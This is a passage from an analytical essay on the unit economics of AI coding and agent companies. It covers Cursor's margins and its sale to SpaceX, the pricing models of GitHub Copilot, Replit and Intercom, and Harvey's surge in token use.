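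The most precise margin figure comes from The Information, which reported in spring 2026 that Cursor's gross margin had been −23% in the quarter ending in January and had only recently turned positive. Cursor was therefore spending $1.23 on direct costs for each dollar of revenue that quarter. The gross loss would have been around $70 million if sales were running at about $1.2 billion a year, as Asplund estimates for the end of 2025. Direct costs per dollar of revenue had to fall by 19% for Cursor to break even at the gross level, and would have had to fall by 76% for it to reach the 70% gross margin of an ordinary software company.

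| Date | Gross margin | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Negative, no figure | Well above $500 million | Dotan |
| Quarter ending January 2026 | −23% | About $1.2 billion (end of 2025) | The Information; revenue from Asplund |
| Early 2026 | Negative for consumers, positive for businesses | Over $2 billion | Forbes, through The Decoder |
| Spring 2026 | Recently positive | $2.7 billion (March) | The Information |
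| June 2026 | About −20% | $4 billion | Asplund |

The last two rows conflict. Asplund may have carried over the winter figure, or the margin may have fallen again. The Information's report deserves more weight because it is closer to the period it describes and gives a direction of change. But a margin that has "recently turned positive" could be 1% or 20%. Cursor also recorded part of its model costs as marketing, which raises the gross margin without reducing the overall loss.

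### A supplier with a cheaper subscription

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, when Cursor's revenue was about $100 million a year. Cursor was an editor with an AI agent inside it. With Claude Code, developers instead gave an agent instructions in a terminal, the text window where programmers run commands. Anthropic was now competing with Cursor, which relied heavily on Anthropic's models to offer good coding help.

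Cursor's pricing mistake came at a bad time. In July 2025 someone on its own forum asked why customers shouldn't go to Anthropic if Cursor was passing on Anthropic's API prices. One reason to stay was the editor. A subscriber who was angry about the new plan had been using Cursor instead of Claude Code because they preferred working in an editor. But as models improved, developers could hand over whole tasks and had less need to watch the code change. Asplund credits Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with speeding up that shift. Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue late that year and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026. Cursor declared a state of emergency and prioritised training its own model.

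Anthropic also had a large advantage on price. According to The Decoder's summary of the Forbes report, an internal Cursor analysis found that a subscriber to Anthropic's $200 Claude plan could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025. A separate source, who had seen analyses of the company's spending patterns, put the figure at about $5,000 by early 2026.

"Computing" could mean what Anthropic spends on running its models or what it would charge for the same use through the API. It probably means the API price, because Cursor knew what Anthropic charged but couldn't see what it spent. The Decoder also objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what the models cost to run. If API sales earn the 65% to 85% gross margin that Nicolas gives for Anthropic as a whole, $5,000 of use at API prices costs Anthropic between $750 and $1,750. Anthropic would then lose between $550 and $1,550, rather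 than $4,800, on a subscriber who paid $200 and used that much.

Cursor competes with Claude Code, so it benefits from an analysis that makes its rival's low prices look unsustainable. The $2,000 and $5,000 figures also come from two different people, who may not have measured the same thing, so the increase between them is uncertain. Both figures are maximums, and a subscriber has to use an agent very heavily to consume $5,000 of tokens in a month. Anthropic can offset some of that cost with revenue from subscribers who use little.

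The gap was even wider for OpenAI's plans. In June 2026, *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported that usage on a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost up to $14,000 a month at API prices.

| Plan | Date | Monthly price | Model use available | Multiple of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Ultra | June 2025 | $200 | At least $400 | 2 |
| Claude | 2025 | $200 | Up to $2,000 | 10 |
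| Claude | Early 2026 | $200 | Up to $5,000 | 25 |
| ChatGPT | June 2026 | $200 | Up to $14,000 | 70 |

The multiples are only roughly comparable, because Cursor's row shows a minimum the company promised and the other rows show estimated maximums. Even so, Cursor could not have closed a gap of this size by negotiating. To match $5,000 of Claude use for $200 and break even on the heaviest subscribers, it would have needed a 96% discount from Anthropic. That is true whether Anthropic's own cost was $750 or $5,000, because Cursor had to pay Anthropic's price, while Anthropic had to cover only its own cost. Economists call the general pattern a margin squeeze, though a low subscription price alone does not prove one.

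### Composer and routing

One option for Cursor was to buy models from another supplier. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 at about a ninth of the blended price of Claude Opus 4, and Cursor offered it to customers the same day. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, praised the model on OpenAI's launch broadcast, and Dotan thought it might rescue the company. OpenAI was an early investor in Cursor and had once tried to buy it. But OpenAI had its own coding agent, Codex, which by Asplund's figures reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in January 2026. Switching to OpenAI would have lowered Cursor's costs but still left it dependent on a supplier that competed with it.

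Cursor's own models, called Composer, offered more independence. A team of about twenty researchers starts from an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, and trains it further on Cursor's own data. Starting from an existing model avoids most of the cost of building a large one from scratch. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to repeat what led to success. The Decoder reports that Composer 1.5 became the second most popular model on Cursor and that running it cost the company much less than renting Anthropic's large models.

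Composer could improve Cursor's gross margin by more than it improves the company's overall finances. The price Cursor pays to use another company's model includes a contribution towards training it, and the whole payment counts as a direct cost of serving customers. Companies usually record spending on training their own models as research, which gross margin excludes. Cursor's margin can therefore rise even if its total spending stays the same. Its total spending on Composer is not public.

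Cursor's use of open-weight base models also carries a political risk. It built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and ChinaTechNews reported in July 2026 that the US Congress was investigating Cursor's use of Chinese models. If Congress restricted such models, Cursor could keep the parameters it had downloaded but might lose customers or need a new base model for the next version.

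Routing lets Cursor use its cheaper models without giving up the expensive ones. Auto already did this in 2025, which suited an unlimited plan because Cursor chose the model and so controlled the cost. Some subscribers suspected that Auto avoided the best models for that reason. In July 2026 the company launched Cursor Router for businesses. The jobs site Simplify reports that the router saved three large customers 30% to 50% compared with using Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who pay by use get most of that saving, but on a flat plan Cursor keeps it. If all the direct costs at a −23% margin were model costs, a 30% saving would raise the margin to 14% and a 50% saving would raise it to about 39%.

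Cursor's evidence for mixing models includes a test in which building a browser with Composer and Opus 4.8 together cost 87% less than with GPT-5.5 alone. ChinaTechNews reports the test alongside comments from Mike Saeks, a Cursor executive who advises companies on what they get for their AI spending. Saeks argued that using a top model for everything is wasteful.

A saving of that size on one large project shows that such a project can contain a lot of work that a cheaper model can do, but not how much of the saving came from Composer. To show that, Cursor would also have to give the cost with Opus 4.8 alone and demonstrate that the two browsers worked equally well. Cursor also sets Composer's price, so what a customer pays may not match what the model costs to run. The smaller savings from Cursor Router are probably a better guide to ordinary work, although the three customers are not a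 random sample and the comparison is with a different model. A more convincing test would use many tasks and an outside judge. The coding index that Amplifying uses for its cost comparisons, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 358 tasks, each run three times.

### The sale to SpaceX

Cursor needed more computing power to train better versions of Composer, so in April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February. Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would now train on xAI's Colossus data centres, Asianet Newsable reports. Asplund says Colossus is planned to have more than 700,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. In return, SpaceX gained a way to improve its Grok models, which had lagged behind rivals at writing code.

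According to PitchBook (2026), a private-market data company, the partnership let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the work they did together. SpaceX listed its shares in June and, days later, signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor's owners would be paid in SpaceX shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before completion (Dina, 2026). The sale closed on August 14 (Nordqvist, 2026).

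Cursor may have been forced to sell. In the winter of 2025–26, it had a margin of −23% and its main supplier had overtaken it in sales. It needed its own models to escape this position, but could not get enough computing power to train them. Asplund presents the sale as giving Cursor a lasting owner that could finance its growth. Truell told staff the merger was "a big risk, or a big bet, that we're making", according to *SpaceX Confirms It Is Buying AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026), which cites reporting by Goel and Rollet for Business Insider.

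But Cursor was not running out of money. Dotan reports that in August 2025 it had about $1 billion in reserves, some 150 employees and low spending. When SpaceX announced its option, Cursor was raising another $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Investors were evidently willing to fund it as an independent company even after the bad winter, and by then its margin was turning positive, according to The Information. The sale price was also six times Cursor's June 2025 valuation of $10 billion. Fortune (2026) put the price at 20 to 30 times annual revenue, and Asplund, who used a later and higher revenue figure, put it at 15 times.

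Whether that was a good price depends on what SpaceX's shares were worth. Fortune warned that SpaceX might be paying with "vastly overvalued shares", and the investment research firm Morningstar estimated their fair value at $62 each. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter, shows about 13.6 billion shares in October, worth roughly $840 billion at Morningstar's estimate. Asplund puts SpaceX's market value in June at $2.5 trillion. If the shares were still near that level when the deal closed and Morningstar is right, Cursor's owners received stock with a fair value of about $20 billion. That would still be double Cursor's valuation of the previous summer, but well below the valuation new investors were offering in April.

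The financial evidence therefore suggests that Cursor sold by choice, but its dependence on suppliers explains much of that choice. With $2 billion of new money, Cursor could have kept paying Anthropic and OpenAI for years, but it could not have become one of the companies that train leading models, and its managers seem to have decided that it needed to be one. When the sale closed, Cursor (2026) told customers that access to SpaceX's GPUs would let it build stronger models that also cost less to run, and pointed to Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early result.

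Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which competes with Cursor's suppliers, and OpenAI set November 12, 2026 as the end of Cursor's access to its models. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, Cursor's main rival, for $1.25 billion a month by Asplund's figures, so it profits from Anthropic's growth.

SpaceX's accounts do not yet show what Cursor earns. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports AI revenue of $7.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that total combines Cursor with Grok and leases of computing power, and SpaceX had owned Cursor for less than seven weeks of the quarter. The financial statements in the quarterly report are unaudited. SpaceX's financial year ends in December, so the first audited accounts to include Cursor should appear in 2027, but even those may include it in the AI business's results without reporting its margin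 separately.

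## GitHub Copilot, Replit and Intercom, and three ways of charging for model costs

When Cursor changed its plan in 2025, it moved part of the cost of heavy use onto its subscribers. Every application company has to decide who pays when a customer uses more of the model than expected. A company that charges a flat fee covers the extra cost itself, while one that charges by the amount used passes it on to the customer. A company can also charge only when its product succeeds, which means it bears the cost of long or failed attempts. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, went from a flat fee to metered pricing in about three years. Replit, whose agent builds software from a user's description, charges for the work the agent does. Intercom charges for each customer-service problem its agent solves.

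### GitHub Copilot

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts code for software developers. In early 2023 individuals paid $10 a month for Copilot, however much they used it. SaaStr cites reports that Microsoft was then losing about $20 a month on the average user and that heavy users cost it up to $80. That implies an average cost of $30 on a $10 subscription, a gross margin of −200%. SaaStr doesn't say who made the estimate and gives no response from Microsoft, so the figures are unconfirmed.

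At the time, Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. GitHub still includes unlimited suggestions of this kind in every paid plan, so they probably cost it far less than $30 a month. Agents later became the expensive part of Copilot.

GitHub first charged for Copilot's model costs by counting requests, replacing unlimited use in mid-2025 with a monthly allowance of "premium requests". Each interaction with a model used one premium request times a multiplier, which was higher for more powerful models, according to GitHub's *What changed with Copilot billing (legacy)*. With a multiplier of 10, one question used ten requests. Subscribers who ran out could continue with a cheaper model.

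The multipliers allowed for differences in price between models but, like Cursor's 500-request plan, not for the length of a task. GitHub (2026) gave this as its reason for dropping the system, saying that it had absorbed much of the rising cost and that premium requests were "no longer sustainable". GitHub was therefore admitting that it subsidised heavy users in 2026, though this doesn't confirm the $20 loss of 2023.

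Since June 1, 2026, GitHub has measured Copilot use in AI credits, each worth one cent. Each interaction uses credits for its input, output and cached tokens at the chosen model's published API price. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, the monthly allowance consists of base credits, which match the subscription price and never change, and a "flex allotment", which may change. GitHub added the flex allotment and a $100 plan called Max after subscribers asked whether the original allowances would be enough. The table shows how many of the first section's eight-step coding tasks a monthly allowance covers at $0.86 per task.

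| Plan | Monthly price | Base credits | Flex allotment | Total | Tasks at $0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $5 | $15 | 17 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $31 | $70 | 81 |
| Max | $100 | $100 | $100 | $200 | 232 |
| Business, per user | $19 | $19 | none | $19 | 22 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $39 | none | $39 | 45 |

Customers pay for everything they use beyond the allowance, but GitHub still carries some risk within it. A Pro+ subscriber who uses all the credits pays $39 for tokens that cost $70 at API prices, so GitHub needs a discount of at least 44% from its model providers to break even. On Max, it needs 50%. The prices GitHub pays are not public.

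GitHub can also raise its effective price without changing the subscription fee, by reducing the flex allotment. GitHub says the allotment will change with model prices, new models and gains in efficiency. If GitHub withdrew it, a Pro subscriber would lose a third of their included use and a Max subscriber would lose half.

From June to August 2026, GitHub gave existing customers promotional credits of $30 per user on the Business plan and $70 on Enterprise. When the promotion ended, included use fell by 37% on Business and 44% on Enterprise, while the price per seat stayed the same.

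Businesses have one advantage over individuals because their credits go into a shared pool. Suppose a company has 100 Business seats, with 80 developers who run ten tasks a month and 20 who run sixty. Together they use $1,720 of tokens, less than the pool of $1,900, so the company owes nothing extra. If each developer had a separate allowance, the 20 heavy users would each exceed theirs by $32.60, and the company would owe another $652. Pooling therefore costs GitHub the money it would otherwise make from light users' unspent credits. According to GitHub, once the pool runs out, use continues by default at a cent per credit unless an administrator has set a budget.

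Customers who had paid for a year in advance kept their premium requests, but GitHub raised their multipliers on June 1, so the same allowance covered less use. Their fixed price therefore did not protect them from rising model costs for the full year. They could cancel for a partial refund or move to a monthly plan.

Metering protects the seller only if customers pay their bills. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) announced stricter checks on new business accounts that pay by credit card or PayPal. It had paused these sign-ups that spring and resumed them on September 1. These customers now pay for each seat before its user gets access, and GitHub may require another payment before they exceed their included use. GitHub cited availability and reliability as its reasons, but the rules also limit how much unpaid usage a customer can run up.

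### Replit

Replit also hosts the software its agent builds. Until the summer of 2025, it charged $0.25 for each checkpoint, a saved version of the project that the agent created as it worked. *Replit just changed their Pricing*, a post by a user (zahirbmirza, 2025), includes the company's email explaining the change. Under the old system, a small edit cost $0.25, and a large task could cost more because it produced several checkpoints. Under "effort-based pricing", each request produces one checkpoint, priced by how much work the agent did.

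The number of checkpoints was a poor measure of a task's cost. If a task used 86 cents of tokens, Replit lost 61 cents when the agent produced one checkpoint and made 14 cents when it produced four. Replit's margin therefore depended partly on how the agent divided up the work.

Replit applied the new prices to new users on June 18 and started moving everyone else over on July 2. Some requests became much cheaper, with charges as low as $0.06. Drawing on Replit's account of the change, the training company GUVI lists three kinds of request: those that became cheaper, those over $1 whose price stayed the same, and those over $1 that became more expensive. The last kind caused most of the complaints. SaaStr puts the price of a complex task at up to $2.

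The new prices were also harder to check. Customers had been able to count checkpoints and multiply by $0.25, but now they had to trust Replit's measurement of effort. On July 11 Replit got that measurement wrong for about 6% of paying users and had to issue refunds and credits, according to Plushcap's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, a summary of Replit's blog post. In the post, which has the same title, Replit defended the new system but admitted that the transition had fallen short of its standards.

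In a Replit forum thread called *Really not a fan of "effort based pricing"*, one user reported after a full billing cycle that their first impression had been wrong and their costs had hardly changed. The same user found it "scary" how quickly they could spend money in the agent's high-power mode. This is only one user's experience, but it suggests that the complaints were partly about not knowing the price in advance.

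SaaStr reports that Replit's gross margin was −14% at the start of 2025 and as high as 36% late in the year, and attributes the swings to the cost of models. Direct costs per dollar of revenue would have fallen 44%, from $1.14 to $0.64. The new pricing probably helped, since it came between the two dates and made customers pay for long tasks. Cheaper models or more hosting sales may also have helped, and the two margin figures don't show how much each contributed.

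SaaStr overstates Replit's margin on hosting. It calculates a margin above 80% by comparing the cost of hosting an average customer's website, about $4, with a $25 subscription. But that subscription also included $25 of usage credits, and a customer who spent them all on the agent would leave Replit with little or nothing to cover the hosting.

By July 2026 Replit had combined metering with a limited flat plan. According to its documentation, subscribers get a Free Mode for everyday work, which costs nothing extra up to an allowance. Replit bears the cost of this mode but can limit it through the allowance. More powerful modes charge by effort and draw on monthly credits first. Replit asks users to confirm before any paid work starts, which should prevent some unexpected charges.

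### Intercom and Decagon

Intercom sells customer-service software, and its agent, Fin, answers questions from its clients' customers. Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) defines a resolution as a conversation that Fin settles without a human taking part. If a human has to take over, the client pays nothing, however long the conversation with Fin lasted.

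Intercom therefore has to cover the cost of failed conversations from the successful ones. If a conversation costs c on average and Fin resolves a share r of them, then

cost per resolution = c / r

and the margin is 1 − c / (r × $0.99). At the 67% average resolution rate that Intercom reported in March 2026, a conversation brings in 66 cents on average, and Intercom loses money if it costs more than that. A client with confusing help pages or unusually difficult questions costs more to serve and pays less.

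Each resolution initially cost Intercom about $1.20, its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, said in a technology talk show interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025). At a price of $0.99, that is a margin of −21%. By May 2025 McCabe was calling margins "very, very healthy", without giving a figure.

The improvement is plausible because a seller that charges per outcome keeps the savings when model costs fall. The price of a given level of model ability fell perhaps five- to tenfold a year over this period. If the whole $1.20 cost of a resolution was model cost and it fell fivefold, a resolution would cost $0.24 and the margin would be 76% at the same price to clients. The actual fall was probably smaller because Fin has also taken on harder problems.

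In March 2026 Intercom widened what it charges for. It now bills for an "outcome", meaning that Fin has completed whatever the client set it up to do, such as collecting the details of a disputed payment and passing the case to a person. Intercom argues that clients often want a human to make the final decision and that Fin has still saved time. That's reasonable, but a client can now pay for both Fin and an employee in the same conversation.

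My AskAI, a competing vendor, objects in its guide *Intercom Fin AI* that Intercom's criteria decide what counts as a resolution. This matters because a customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. My AskAI also complains that clients pay more as Fin improves, even if the improvement comes from their own work on their help pages. This objection is weaker, because each extra resolution costs the client $0.99 and saves an employee from dealing with the problem, which usually costs more.

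Intercom has also reduced its dependence on other companies' models. Fin's main answering model was first a version of OpenAI's GPT and later Anthropic's Sonnet 4. In March 2026 Intercom replaced it with its own model, Apex, for nearly all English-language chats and emails. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) describes Apex as far cheaper than any other available model but gives no cost per resolution. Intercom remained a heavy customer of Anthropic for other parts of Fin and for its own programmers.

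VentureBeat reports that in Intercom's tests, Apex resolved 73.1% of problems, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The two-point difference is worth about two cents per conversation to Intercom. Intercom says Fin was resolving almost two million problems a week, which implies around three million conversations, so two more points would bring in about $3 million a year, a small addition to the nearly $100 million Fin was already earning. Apex's lower running cost may matter more, because Intercom's price doesn't depend on it.

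McCabe predicted that rivals would also need their own models and thought Intercom had at least a year's lead. Six months later Decagon, one of those rivals, was already sending about 80% of customer requests through its own models. The figure comes from a Bloomberg report summarised in *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. It is a share of requests, so Decagon's spending on outside models may have fallen by less than 80%. If the remaining requests were the hard ones and cost five times as much each, they would still account for more than half of its model costs.

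### When the cost of a task doubles

Suppose a customer gives an agent 100 problems a month and the agent solves 60. Each attempt costs the seller $0.30 in model use, or $30 in total. A seller that charges $0.99 per solved problem receives $59.40. Suppose also that a flat-rate seller charges $59.40 a month, and that a metered seller charges a fixed $29.40 plus the model use at cost, which comes to the same total. Each seller has $29.40 left after model costs, a margin of 49%.

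If the agent uses twice as many tokens per problem, or the provider doubles its price, each attempt costs $0.60. The table also shows what happens if each attempt still costs $0.30 but the customer brings twice as many problems, or if the agent solves only 40 of the original 100.

| | Flat fee | Metered | $0.99 per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays at the start | $59.40 | $59.40 | $59.40 |
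| Seller keeps | $29.40 | $29.40 | $29.40 |
| **Cost per attempt doubles:** customer pays | $59.40 | $89.40 | $59.40 |
| Seller keeps | −$0.60 | $29.40 | −$0.60 |
| **Number of problems doubles:** customer pays | $59.40 | $89.40 | $118.80 |
| Seller keeps | −$0.60 | $29.40 | $58.80 |
| **Success rate falls to 40%:** customer pays | $59.40 | $59.40 | $39.60 |
| Seller keeps | $29.40 | $29.40 | $9.60 |

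When the cost per attempt doubles, metered customers pay the whole increase (100% pass-through), while customers on a flat fee or an outcome price pay none of it. The outcome seller's cost per solved problem rises from $0.50 ($0.30 per attempt divided by a 0.6 success rate) to $1.00, one cent more than the $0.99 it charges.

Outcome pricing therefore gives the seller no more protection against its model provider than a flat fee does. It protects the seller when a customer has more problems to solve, because revenue grows with the number of solutions. But revenue also falls if the agent gets worse, a risk that flat-fee and metered sellers don't have in the short run.

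In practice, a rise in model prices doesn't always raise the customer's bill on a metered plan. Copilot Pro's $15 allowance would cover 50 tasks at $0.30 each but only 25 at $0.60, so a subscriber who stopped at the limit would get less work for the same bill, as on Cursor's plan. Metered sellers can also lose from a price rise if customers respond by running fewer tasks or cancelling.

### How customers and sellers respond

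Metered plans give customers a financial reason to limit their use, which flat plans do not. When GitHub switched Copilot to credits, some subscribers said they had used up a month's allowance in a day, according to *Combien coûte l'IA*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. That is plausible, since 17 fairly ordinary agent tasks would exhaust the Pro allowance. Washington University in St. Louis told staff in its *GitHub cost model update* that it would end shared access to Copilot through the university's licence on July 1, 2026, and that anyone who wanted to keep access would have to link a source of funding.

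A client that pays per outcome has little reason to limit use but may change which problems it sends. If it answers simple questions with a free help page and leaves only difficult ones to the agent, the seller gets longer conversations and fewer resolutions, each still priced at $0.99.

How a seller charges also affects which model it wants to use. As with Cursor's router, a flat-rate seller keeps what it saves by using a cheaper model, while a metered seller passes most of the saving on. GitHub still keeps the saving on subscribers who never reach their allowance. A metered seller that adds a percentage to its model costs earns more per task from an expensive model.

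GitHub has nevertheless encouraged customers to use cheaper combinations of models. It takes 10% off model costs when they let Copilot choose the model, and in October 2026 it launched Copilot Fusion, which can start with a cheap model and call on a stronger one if the result isn't good enough. *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) reports tests by Artificial Analysis in which Fusion cost $5.59 a task, compared with $11.42 for Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5.5. Fusion scored 60 on the overall index and Claude Code about 62, but on a test of changes to existing code Fusion scored 51 and Claude Code 56. Microsoft's chief executive has promoted savings of up to 77%, which was the largest reduction in GitHub's own tests.

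A metered seller is most likely to cut its customers' bills because of competition. Artificial Analysis also tested Devin Fusion, a rival that mixes models in a similar way, and it cost $8.00 a task. At these costs, a Copilot Pro allowance would cover two of the benchmark's tasks with Fusion but only one at Claude Code's cost, so the saving makes a $10 plan considerably more useful.

Other changes go in the opposite direction. On September 28, 2026, GitHub raised the default effort level for Copilot's code reviews from Lite to Balanced and advised customers to check how this would affect their usage. The reviews may well be better, but customers pay for the extra work in credits unless they change the setting back. A seller charging a flat rate would have had to pay for that work itself.

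Outcome pricing looks as if it should solve this problem, because the seller earns nothing from a cheap model that fails. It does so only up to a point. A cheaper model is worth using whenever

saving per attempt > $0.99 × fall in success rate.

In the example with 100 problems, suppose the seller switches to a model that costs $0.15 per attempt instead of $0.30 but solves 45 problems instead of 60. The seller saves $15.00 and loses $14.85 in revenue, so it gains 15 cents. The client must pay its own staff to handle 15 more problems. If each costs $5, the client is about $60 worse off, even with the lower bill. But clients can track resolution rates, and Intercom promotes Fin on how many problems it solves, so a seller that let its rate fall this far would probably lose business.

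## Harvey, whose margin turned negative as use grew

Harvey makes an AI assistant that lawyers use to draft documents, research the law and check large collections of contracts. Winston Weinberg, a former litigator, and Gabe Pereyra, an AI researcher, founded the company in 2022. By September 2026 it had more than 3,000 customers, including 80% of the top 100 US law firms, and over $400 million in annualised revenue, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). Harvey charges a flat price for each lawyer, and in the first half of 2026 those lawyers began to use the models far more than the price allowed for.

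Sacra's *Harvey embeds ex-lawyers in customer success* puts the starting price at about $1,200 per lawyer a month, on twelve-month contracts with a minimum of roughly 20 seats. The smallest customer therefore pays about $288,000 a year. In Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning*, a June 2026 interview, Pereyra said drafting one document can cost $20 and reviewing 100,000 contracts can cost $20,000. Sixty such drafts would use up one lawyer's monthly fee, and the review would use up the monthly fees of almost 17 lawyers.

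Seat pricing works well while customers use the product lightly. In 2025, Harvey reported that 77% of its seats were in use, so nearly a quarter brought in revenue at almost no model cost. Each user's monthly queries had grown 60% in a year, which is fast but manageable if token prices are falling. Unfiltered Bits' *Squeezed between two pricing models* argues that legal AI companies set their prices expecting token prices to fall. Token prices did fall, but use grew much faster.

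Some of Harvey's competitors have responded by charging for use. Gartner's *Legal AI Vendors Are Shifting to Consumption-Based Pricing Models* (2026) describes a move towards combining licence fees with usage charges, and Harvey's main rival, Legora, has announced prices that take tokens into account. Law360's *Harvey Sticks With Seat-Based Pricing Amid Usage Debate* reports that Harvey kept its seat pricing after a major product overhaul. However, Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* says Harvey is thought to be working on a new pricing model, and Pereyra told Sourcery that he and Weinberg had always planned to sell seats first and charge for consumption later.

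### Two changes of course on models

Until 2025 Harvey relied on OpenAI, one of its investors, and had its own model fine-tuned for legal work. It tested models on BigLaw Bench, a set of legal questions it had written. By mid-2025, general-purpose models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all beat Harvey's specialised model on this test, according to Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025), and Harvey gave up on its model.

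Harvey then began routing work among several providers. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at drafting, while OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were better suited to complex pre-trial work. Lawyers could choose a model or let Harvey choose one, as McKay explains in *Harvey AI Now Offers Anthropic and Google Models*. By April 2026 Harvey was using Claude Opus 4.6 for difficult reasoning, GPT-5.2 for long documents with reliable sources, and smaller models for processing documents in bulk, according to Blockchain News.

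Law firms have their own reason to want several providers. Pereyra gives the example of a firm that uses only Anthropic's models and wants to represent OpenAI, which would not let the firm send its confidential documents to a competitor. A law firm could therefore lose clients if it used a product that runs on only one provider's models.

Harvey kept growing after it dropped its own model. Its annualised revenue rose from $50 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million in November 2025. Sacra's *Implementation beats model training in legal AI* uses this period to argue that fitting into lawyers' daily work matters more than training a model. The timing can't prove that, but Harvey clearly didn't need its own model to win customers. It returned to training in 2026, when the cost of renting models became a problem. On August 20 it announced Tenet, which it made by further training Kimi K3, an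 open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### Thirteen times as many tokens

Bloomberg reported on September 21, 2026 that Harvey's gross margin had fallen from about 50% at the start of the year to about −50% by June, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), other unnamed people told Bloomberg that the margin had turned positive again after Tenet's launch "and other changes". Harvey declined to comment on its finances but said its token use had grown twentyfold.

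Use grew because Harvey, which had started as a chat assistant, moved in early 2026 to agents that run on its servers and carry out long tasks. Constantin dates the jump in use to a March update to these agents. In Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens*, Weinberg said that Harvey's customers used 1 trillion tokens in January and would use 12 or 13 trillion in June. Queries per user were doubling every quarter, and some of the documents Harvey produced ran to more than 100 pages.

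Harvey's growth figures differ but are probably compatible. Thirteenfold growth by June fits well with Artificial Lawyer's figure of fourteenfold growth over six months, which excludes embedding tokens (used to index text for searching). The twentyfold figure came three months later. Constantin describes it as growth "this year", while Darth Sahara, who used Constantin's article as a source, describes it as growth over a year. If Harvey counted from January, its customers were using about 20 trillion tokens a month by September, and growth had slowed from about 67% a month in the first half of the year to about 15% a month over the summer.

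Harvey's revenue grew far less than its token use, which rose thirteenfold. Monetizely estimates annualised revenue at $190 million in January, and Weinberg put it at $300 million in June, a rise of 58%. If revenue per seat stayed the same, that rise came entirely from having about 1.6 times as many users, and heavier use by each user brought in no extra money. Queries per user, doubling every quarter, would have grown about 3.2 times over the five months. Together, the growth in users and in queries per user explains a fivefold increase in tokens, so each query must also have used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

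These figures suggest that Harvey's direct costs were roughly $2.90 per million tokens. Annualised revenue of $300 million is $25 million a month. At a −50% margin, direct costs are one and a half times revenue, or $37.5 million, and dividing that by 13 trillion tokens gives the estimate. The table gives the same calculation for January and an upper limit for September, when the margin was positive by an unknown amount.

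| 2026 | Monthly revenue | Gross margin | Implied direct costs | Monthly tokens | Direct cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $15.8 million | 50% | $7.9 million | 1 trillion | $7.90 |
| June | $25 million | −50% | $37.5 million | 13 trillion | $2.90 |
| September | $33.3 million | Above zero | Under $33.3 million | 20 trillion | Under $1.70 |

Harvey's cost per token seems to have fallen by almost two thirds while its margin collapsed. Part of the drop in cost is misleading, because direct costs include hosting, customer support and other expenses that don't rise with every token. If those other expenses stayed constant from January to June, they were about $5.5 million a month, and the models cost about $2.50 per million tokens. That is a believable price for agents, which mostly reread cached text, and it is close to the $2.10 per million tokens for the eight-step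 coding task in the first section.

If Harvey's direct cost per token had been half as high in June, its margin would have been 25% instead of −50%. If only model costs had halved and the other $5.5 million in costs had stayed the same, the margin would have been 14%. To break even by raising prices, Harvey would have had to charge 50% more per seat, or $1,800 a month at its starting price. Annual contracts would have delayed the increase for many customers. If renewals are spread evenly, only about half of customers renew in any six months.

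These estimates rely on unconfirmed margins. Annualised revenue also overstates what a fast-growing company earns in a month if it includes contracts that have just begun. Lower monthly revenue would mean lower costs at the same margin.

Harvey could absorb a gross loss of $12.5 million a month in the short term, because it had raised $1.2 billion by June and raised another $550 million in September. But use was growing much faster than revenue. At June's cost per token, the 20 trillion tokens used in September would have resulted in a margin of about −73%.

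### What brought the margin back

For the margin to be positive in September, the direct cost per token must have fallen at least 42% since June if customers were using 20 trillion tokens a month, or at least 11% if use had stayed at 13 trillion.

Tenet was probably not the main cause. In August, a month before Bloomberg's article, Harvey called the model a "research preview" and said the company needed more computing power to bring this work "from research to production". A model at that stage could hardly have taken over enough of Harvey's traffic to reverse a loss of this size by itself.

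The "other changes" are more likely explanations. Sourcery reported in June that Harvey was already sending more of its work to open-weight models, including some it had trained further. Cheaper models from its existing providers could also have helped, since Anthropic released Opus 5 that summer at half the price of Fable 5. Harvey has not said how much each change saved.

Some of the improvement may also come from accounting. As with Cursor's Composer models, Harvey's gross margin probably excludes training costs. Weinberg said much of September's new funding would go into computing power for Harvey's agent software and its next models. Harvey's gross margin could therefore recover more than its overall finances.

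### Renting or owning

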